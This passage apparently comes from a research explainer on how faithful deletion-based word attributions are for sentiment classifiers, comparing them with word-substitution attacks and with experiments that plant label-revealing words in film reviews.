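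One reason for the disagreement is that replacing some words affects a prediction much more than deleting them. Yin and colleagues note that deleting "hate" from a positive review would hardly affect the prediction, but replacing it with a more negative verb might flip the label. An attack could exploit this word even though it would score as unimportant in a deletion test.

The study doesn't establish how closely attack success corresponds to faithfulness. Its attack perturbed word vectors instead of substituting real words, and the size of a perturbation is not the same as the number of queries or the success rate. Comprehensiveness is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness, so a weak correlation could result from flaws in either measure.

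Planted faults offer a more independent measure. Zhou and Shah gave film reviews random labels, then edited the texts so that only certain words revealed the label. In one version, they inserted a single word such as "terrible" or "excellent", and deletion scores always ranked it first. In another, small words throughout the text revealed the label. For example, they changed articles to "a" for one label and "the" for the other.

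In this second version, about 27% of the words belonged to the groups that could reveal the label. Deletion scores put only 40% of these words at the top of the ranking, compared with 65% for SHAP, 50% for gradient saliency and 27% for random scores. They were the worst of the six methods tested, probably because removing one of many clues had little effect on the output. The one-word attack had flipped the most labels when guided by deletion scores, but it targeted the ordinary classifier rather than the one with planted clues, so this comparison is indirect.

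Researchers could test this directly by attacking the classifiers with planted clues. They would run the same word-replacement attack with each attribution method and with a random order, count the queries used for scoring, and compare the results with how well each method ranked the clues. They would also need many methods, because a rank correlation across six has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, while one across 20 has to reach only about 0.45.
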